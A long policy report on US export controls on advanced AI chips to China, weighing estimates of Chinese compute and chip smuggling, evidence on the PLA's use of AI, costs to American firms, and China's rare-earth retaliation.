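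The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there if they report the shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

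Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS may still change the details.

BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "unprecedented" and took it as proof that the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

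### Dutch and Japanese machines

The United States can't control chipmaking machines effectively without help from other countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed licences to export the most advanced of its older deep ultraviolet machines, and a year later the government extended the requirement to more models.

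Japan is home to Tokyo Electron, a major supplier of equipment for coating and etching chips. In July 2023 the Japanese government began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rule doesn't name China, but exporters need an individual licence for China and can use a simpler procedure for most friendly countries.

Both countries' first controls were narrower than the American ones. They covered particular machines, while BIS also restricted help from American engineers and parts for whole factories. The United States can apply the foreign direct product rule to foreign machines that contain American technology, but it exempted both countries from much of the December 2024 expansion because they had their own controls. Allies therefore have a reason to adopt controls, since doing so lets them keep making the decisions about their own companies.

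### Bills on location and remote access

Customs officers can check a chip's first destination but can't track where it goes afterward. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometres away by cable. For a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. This method shows only where the chip is, so it wouldn't stop a customer in Shenzhen from renting a chip in Singapore.

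The Remote Access Security Act would cover that customer by extending export control law to remote access. The November rule covers many of the same cases, but it applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Those chips never leave the country, so a law on access could reach them more easily than a rule on shipments. Nanos, Patel and Sherman also expect the MATCH Act to advance, a bill meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

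### Why deny China the chips?

The official case begins with how the PLA can use computing power. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also listed other uses, including autonomous military systems, designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and surveilling citizens. BIS presumably relied partly on intelligence that it can't publish. The PLA's purchase records, some of which mention foreign chips, support the general claim but not every item on the list.

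BIS is concerned about these military uses, but it doesn't limit its controls to military buyers. It cites military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of combining civilian and military technology. BIS says that Beijing spends heavily to "eliminate barriers" between the two sectors, which makes it harder to tell who will end up using an item. A university could buy chips for weather research and lend them to a missile laboratory, and the American seller would have no way of knowing.

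Some supporters of controls say that Chinese companies must serve the PLA. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a company would find it very hard to refuse a direct order. This duty doesn't show that every company is already helping, but it justifies treating any large Chinese buyer as a possible military supplier. That is enough reason to require a licence for sales to these buyers, though less clearly enough to refuse one every time.

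Supporters of export controls focus on chips because chips are hard to replace. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that chips and the tools for making them are "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". A country without the best chipmaking machines may need many years to build a factory that can compete with TSMC's. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had the opposite interest and still said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

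Restricting chip exports matters only if more computing power produces better AI. Developers have found for years that models improve fairly predictably when trained with more computing power. A company with more chips can also try more ideas and run more copies of the finished model, which would help an army that wanted thousands of AI agents to sort intelligence. The argument is weaker for drones, which need much less computing power.

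Better methods can partly make up for fewer chips. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the computing power of their American rivals, and the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it once did in image recognition. They would need 3.3 halvings to reach today's American level, so they would get there about two and a half years later. If purchases of H200 chips reduced the gap to fivefold, the delay would fall to about 21 months. On these assumptions, controls can delay China's progress but not stop it.

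Officials have disagreed about how much delay to aim for. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in some technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell is closer to the approach Sullivan rejected.

Amodei and others who worry about the technology itself also want the delay to improve safety. A developer with a rival two years behind can spend six months testing a dangerous model without losing its lead, while one with a rival two months behind probably can't. This fits the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that a leader takes more risks when it sees a competitor close behind. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race one another, and export controls don't slow any of them down. Unless American companies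 agree to use the time for testing, or the government makes them, a longer lead over China may add little to safety.

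## Have export controls slowed China's military AI?

Export controls can slow the PLA's use of AI only if four claims hold:

1. The controls reduce the number of advanced chips that China gets.
2. Fewer chips leave China with less computing power.
3. Less computing power makes Chinese AI models weaker.
4. Weaker models make the PLA's AI weaker.

Good evidence supports the claims about chips and computing power, although smuggling and overseas rentals have made up part of the shortage. The evidence about models is mixed, and there is almost no direct evidence about the PLA. The controls have probably delayed the military uses that need the most computing power, perhaps by months, but have hardly affected drones.

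### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations a second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

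| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | How ChinaTalk estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal imports** | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data, mostly from company filings |
| **Smuggled chips** | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on known cases |
| **Chips from Chinese companies** | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| **Chips rented abroad** | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres |

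Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of the computing power China has imported legally comes from about 1.5 million H20s. Together they have only as much computing power as 224,000 H100s, but their fast memory leaves China better equipped to run models than these totals imply.

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk had exact numbers for a few data centres, guessed a range for others, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so wide that it mostly shows how little people outside the cloud companies know.

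But some of the deals are public. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Both deals were legal at the time. The November 2026 rule on remote access could end many such deals, but it is too new to have had much effect.

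Chinese companies seem able to train large models on chips rented abroad. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* checks the total by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need. It also arrives at about 2.8 million, but the author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the two rough estimates may agree by luck.

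Nobody knows how much computing power China would have without the controls, but Nvidia's past sales give a rough idea. In November 2023 the company said that China and other newly restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have 4 million. It has about 1.8 million on its own territory and rents perhaps another million. The comparison is crude, because Nvidia's figure included other countries and Chinese demand might have changed anyway. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen.

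American rules are only part of the reason for the chip shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Washington's policy on the H200 would let China buy almost a million of the chips. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), only about 40,000 had arrived by November. Beijing has been pressing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so some of the gap is probably its own choice.

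### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small numbers of chips and through real cloud companies that buy many and pass some on, using press reports and other public data where it could. If the median is right, smuggled chips supplied about a tenth of the AI training compute China acquired that year.

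Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power inside China. Epoch AI used two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

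The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. If they had found 200,000, for example, the true total could be anywhere from 250,000 to 2 million.

The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for the Chinese side of the trade. A mistake in CNAS's work could therefore have affected all three.

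Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, in March 2026 over a scheme that allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but that other passages suggest they believe at least half of the servers did. Grunewald adds that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts to run them, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

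The other large case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia's auditors could find only about 86,000 of them in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Excluding Megaspeed would reduce the total on Epoch AI's list from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

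Most other prosecutions are much smaller. One American plea deal covers 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the head of Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long said that Nvidia's most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of an American investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control where its chips go after a sale.

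Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because he had strong commercial reasons to deny it, but it is not evidence of how much happens. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) argues that the hearings' most important purpose was to find out how many chips had been diverted, and that Huang could not or would not say. McGuire also says that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

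The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues (2026) say in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Parshall's 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that is the power draw of over 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips do more computation per watt. The figure is well above Epoch AI's median, but that estimate only covers chips through the end of 2025.

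SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind this figure, so outsiders can't fully check it. Nanos and colleagues published some supporting trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Such shipments can be legal, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

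The prices are harder to explain, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of that money went on eight-chip AI servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds a similar discrepancy on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

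Very little of this trade can be traced shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and procurement records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million, counting only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. The true amount is almost certainly far larger, but any precise figure for it is an estimate from a model.

### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

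Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is increasing its output quickly. Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, and later estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted from all Chinese companies in previous years. That is still less than 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which equals about 23 million H100s.

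Huawei's newest chip does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main limit on how many Huawei can make is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated this year's output by adding up the memory available from each source:

| Memory | Huawei chips it can supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Slower memory, probably Chinese** | 750,000 |
| **Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025** | 430,000 |
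| **Chinese high-bandwidth memory** | 240,000 |
| **Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory** | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 also contained processors made by TSMC. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, though Chinese memory makers might expand faster than Epoch AI forecasts.

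The controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore seem to have worked better than those on finished chips. A smuggled server works as soon as someone plugs it in. Smuggled memory also helps Huawei, but the company still needs a factory to make the processors, and that factory needs machines, spare parts and skilled engineers for years.

### Do fewer chips make Chinese models weaker?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. As of December, they still seem to be some months behind. The true gap may be larger, because American companies do not release some of their strongest models publicly.

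A seven-month lag is much shorter than one would expect from the difference in chips. The rest of the world has about six times as much AI computing power as China, even counting the chips China rents. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months, a sixfold disadvantage should leave China almost two years behind.

One explanation is that computing power matters less than supporters of the controls think. A developer that follows others can read their research and avoid their mistakes. Chinese companies have also reportedly trained their models on the answers of American models, a shortcut called distillation. American companies spend much of their computing power serving customers, which doesn't directly improve the next model.

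Another explanation is that Chinese developers still get American chips despite the controls. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese developers now use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. If this access is part of why Chinese models are good, a small gap doesn't prove that cutting off the chips would be useless.

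Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions, according to the Hudson Institute. The institute favours strict controls, but these executives had little to gain from telling investors and customers that they were short of chips. Moonshot paused new subscriptions when it neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

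Moonshot's pause shows that a company can have an excellent model and still be unable to run enough copies of it. Comparisons of the best models leave out this problem. An army that relied on AI agents would have it too.

Less computing power has therefore probably weakened Chinese AI, but it may affect a model's quality less than the number of people who can use it.

### What do the PLA's purchases show?

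Until recently the PLA relied heavily on AI chips designed by American companies. In a 2022 study, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 97 AI chips in public PLA purchase records. Nearly all of them were American designs, and CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

The PLA kept asking for American chips after the controls began. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and over 540 of them name a chip model. Nvidia's A100, banned since October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 in 58.

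WireScreen's title is stronger than its evidence because, as The Wire China points out, the records don't show whether the controlled chips reached the military. The records do contain signs that the controls caused trouble, including failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. These signs are the most direct evidence that the controls have affected the PLA, though WireScreen concludes that they haven't cut off its access.

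In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick describe why some PLA units wanted Nvidia chips. In May 2025, a laboratory requested 16 H100s to research how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July, another buyer requested a server with H20s to run simulations. A 2024 request was for time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips, so the PLA may not need to own the chips it uses.

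These requests are small compared with the supply of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 466,000 chips were smuggled, or roughly 29,000 for every chip the laboratory wanted. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 computers. Even if each held eight AI chips, the cluster would need fewer than 4,000, less than 1% of the smuggled supply. Controls that leave hundreds of thousands of chips in China can raise the price the PLA pays, but they can't reliably stop it from getting a few thousand.

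Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. McFaul and Bresnick's records contradict the idea that the PLA doesn't want these chips, but many of the records also require Chinese technology. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Chinese defence contractors now advertise their use of Huawei's chips, while Nvidia hardware still appears often. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their records can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

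The controls may affect the PLA more through the Chinese companies whose models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems using DeepSeek's models to translate documents, compare images and control groups of uncrewed vehicles. They also found a request from Anhui province for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so a chip shortage that held back DeepSeek would also hold back the PLA.

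How much it would do so depends on the use:

| Military use | Computing power needed | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone guidance** | A small chip in each drone and a modest cluster for training | Very small |
| **Simulation** | From one server to a supercomputer | Small for most jobs, larger for the biggest |
| **Intelligence analysis with large models** | Grows with the number of users and documents | The PLA can run fewer copies at once |
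| **Cyber operations with AI agents** | A very good model and many copies of it | Probably the largest |

Nobody has measured these effects, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on how much computing power each use needs. It is consistent with McFaul and Bresnick's general claim that more American computing power would strengthen China's military AI, but it gives little reason to expect the controls to stop Chinese drones.

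Rented chips are also less useful to an army than to a company. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site, while cloud computing is good enough for training models and analysing intelligence. In a war, the United States would probably cut off any overseas data centre it could reach, leaving the PLA with the models it had already downloaded and the chips inside China.

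How quickly an army adopts new software may matter more than the gap between American and Chinese models. Suppose American forces start using a new model after one month, the PLA takes a year, and Chinese models are seven months behind. The PLA would then be 18 months behind, with 11 of those months due to slower adoption. If export controls caused half of the gap between models, they would account for three and a half of the 18 months.

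### Why is the effect hard to isolate?

Stockpiles delay the effect of any ban. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s in the year or so before BIS restricted those chips in October 2023. A model released in 2025 may have used chips that were legal when its developer bought them, so its quality is weak evidence of the effect of the rules in force when it came out.

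The rules also changed too often for a clean comparison. Washington reversed its restriction on the H20 within months, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Epoch AI thinks the American ban gave buyers more reason to smuggle. If legal sales fell by 100,000 chips and smuggling rose by 60,000, China would lose 40,000 chips, but counting only legal sales would overstate the effect.

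More efficient methods can hide the effects of a chip shortage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarce chips probably encouraged many of the efficiency improvements that Chinese developers have published. But developers everywhere want to save computing power, so some of these improvements would have happened anyway. American companies can also use the published improvements, which helps them stay ahead.

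Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect either. The first chip controls came in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Investment in AI then rose sharply in both countries, for reasons unrelated to export rules.

The seven-month gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much export controls have slowed China, because the size of the gap without them is unknown. If Chinese models would have been only two months behind, the controls account for the other five months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, because American companies had more experience and money, the controls have achieved nothing so far. The large difference in chips makes some effect likely but doesn't show how big it is.

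## What do export controls cost, and can they backfire?

Most critics of export controls accept that the controls make advanced chips scarcer in China. They object that the harm to the United States is too great to justify delaying China by an amount nobody can measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

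### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Huang argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the determination and government support to catch up. They do have government support. China set up a state chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and the fund raised a further 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Some provinces have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

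The Chinese government has also kept Nvidia out of the Chinese market. In August 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. A month later it reportedly told large technology companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, and that autumn it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

Supporters of controls reply that this drive began long before October 2022. The first fund dates from 2014, and the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan from 2015. The 2019 funding is weaker evidence, because by then the United States had put the memory maker Jinhua and the telecoms company Huawei on its trade blacklist.

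The controls probably had more effect on Chinese companies than on the Chinese government. Before them, a company like Alibaba had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei. Once Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any time, buying from a Chinese supplier became a sensible precaution. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, found that Chinese companies on American control lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. They also bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls didn't reach, such as ASML before the Dutch government restricted it.

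New customers help Huawei only if it can get enough memory to make more chips. A ban on finished chips alone would have mostly helped Huawei, but combined with the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, it gives Huawei a protected market that it can't yet supply.

### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia wants Chinese developers to keep using its products. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, so moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they all learn Huawei's software, other countries may later find it easier to buy Huawei's chips.

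David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar argument in July 2025 for letting Nvidia sell the H20. He didn't want to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, because Huawei could use the profits to grow and compete with American companies abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark reportedly offended Chinese leaders and contributed to their decision to discourage H20 purchases.

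This plan works only as long as China allows itself to depend on American chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. A government willing to accept slower AI progress for a few years can stop buying American chips once its own are good enough, and it will have used the American ones until then.

Nvidia's sales to China also take little business from Huawei while chips are scarce. Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million chips in a year and Chinese companies want 4 million. Nvidia could sell them 2.5 million without taking any customers from Huawei, and China would have far more computing power. Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei only once Huawei could make nearly 4 million, and by then Beijing would have little reason to let Nvidia sell in China. Keeping Chinese developers used to Nvidia's software is a stronger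 reason to sell than depriving Huawei of revenue, but even those habits change if the government orders companies to switch.

### What have American companies lost?

When the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and missed another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, then estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

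But Nvidia has grown quickly without China. Its revenue more than doubled to $115.84 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, and its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). If revenue stayed at $115.84 billion a quarter, Huang's entire $50 billion would add about 11% to the annual total. The true loss is probably smaller, because Nvidia can make only so many chips, and some of those it doesn't sell to China go to other customers.

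*Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that lower revenue leads to less research, and so to worse American chips in the next generation. It models American chipmakers losing the whole Chinese market, which is more than the present controls require. The argument doesn't fit Nvidia well. Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year, so it isn't short of money for research. The argument fits the makers of chipmaking machines better. Applied Materials and Lam Research each earned roughly two-fifths of their revenue in China in 2024, although some of that came from Chinese factories stockpiling machines before the rules tightened.

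Crosignani and colleagues provide the best evidence on companies that fared worse than Nvidia. They used data on business relationships to identify American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions that BIS had put on its control lists. They compared these suppliers with unaffected American companies of similar size in the same industry at the same time.

The affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended. They also dropped some Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed ones. Over the next three years, they found no new customers at home or in friendly countries to replace the ones they had lost. Their share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their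 revenue, profits and employment fell too, and banks became less willing to lend to them. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

The $130 billion is investors' estimate of the companies' future losses, and it leaves out any gain in national security. Crosignani and colleagues' data end around the time of the first AI chip controls, so the data mostly measure the effect of blacklisting particular customers. The researchers cite a separate economic model in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could leave Americans better off overall. They also suggest that controls may need to come with policies that raise demand at home. The AI boom has already raised domestic demand for AI chips, which is probably why Nvidia escaped the losses that other suppliers suffered.

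Export controls may also gradually reduce American suppliers' sales outside China. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* argues that foreign companies may avoid these suppliers because they fear future restrictions. It cites the suppliers' failure to find new customers in allied countries, but three years may be too short to replace a large Chinese buyer.

### Loans and servers on hold

The November 2026 rule on remote access has already delayed business in Asia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues add that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

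Lenders have become cautious too, especially with "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) and The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describe five deals in difficulty:

| Borrower | Loan | Project | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridge Data Centres** | $6.6 billion | Partly for Malaysian sites with clients such as ByteDance | Delayed sharing the loan among banks |
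| **Zankore** | Up to $3.1 billion | Nvidia chips for Indonesia | Stopped sharing out the loan, none of which Zankore has drawn |
| **PaleBlueDot** | About $600 million | A South Korean site for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu | Asked whether it needs a licence |
| **Digital Halo** | $372 million | A Malaysian site that serves Alibaba | At least one bank declined to underwrite it fully |
| **GMI Cloud** | $300 million | A Thai site expected to serve Tencent | A credit fund stepped back |

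The five delayed loans total almost $11 billion, but they may still be made. Four of the projects also have Chinese customers, so their difficulties are partly an intended effect of the rule. The harm to Zankore looks more like a side effect. An Indonesian telecoms company is developing the project with Nokia and Nvidia, and lenders don't know whether the chips will be allowed into the country at all.

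The delays are small compared with the whole market. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to AsiaOne's report. But nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of how lenders will behave in 2027.

### How did China use rare earths?

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, including those in drones and missiles. It can cause shortages without banning exports by requiring exporters to get a licence and name the final customer. Officials can then delay the paperwork, approve only small amounts or refuse military buyers.

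| When | What Washington did | How Beijing responded |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2024** | Restricted advanced memory and more chipmaking machines | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later |
| **April 2025** | Imposed large tariffs | Required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them |
| **September–October 2025** | Extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Added five rare earths and claimed control over foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese ones |
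| **November 2026** | Restricted remote access to chips | Threatened countermeasures |

The licences quickly disrupted manufacturing. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The October rules would have gone further. They copied the reach of the American foreign direct product rule, which showed that other governments can use the same legal method.

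Washington gave way several times. In July 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed weeks earlier. It also allowed sales of the H20 again, which Lutnick described as part of a deal over magnets. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries and cut one of its tariffs on China from 20% to 10%. In return Beijing suspended its October rules and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept the April licences.

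The truce is still holding, but barely. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China extended its waivers for some critical minerals until 10 January 2027. On 21 November 2026, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. A former Chinese official told its reporters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", so that it always has something left to withhold.

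American export controls are only partly to blame for China's restrictions. China introduced the April licences in response to tariffs, and it had already restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat. But the ban of December 2024 was a direct response to chip controls, and the concessions show that Beijing can sometimes make Washington withdraw a rule. The threat should weaken as other countries open mines and refineries. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. China's restrictions are pushing the United States towards self-reliance, and Huang says American controls are having the same effect on China.

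### What do other countries think?

Wen (2026) explains in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia attracted data centres partly because it was willing to do business with both powers. The November rule makes that harder. Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that operators in the region had signed up for might never appear, but a property consultant said that investors had become more selective and had not left.

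The Southeast Asian governments have mostly offered to cooperate. Singapore says it doesn't condone companies using the country to get round other countries' laws, and a Thai vice minister says Thailand doesn't want to be a hub for moving American goods to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking businesses about its effects. Malaysia told data centres not to serve Megaspeed and six related entities after Washington blacklisted them.

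These governments may be making polite statements only because they need American chips and Huawei can't yet supply enough to replace them. Some businesses are openly worried. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for better guidance on licences, and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that exemptions could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators. A country that hoped to build its own AI industry may end up renting computing power from Microsoft or Amazon. If Chinese chips improve, these countries will have a reason and an opportunity to switch.

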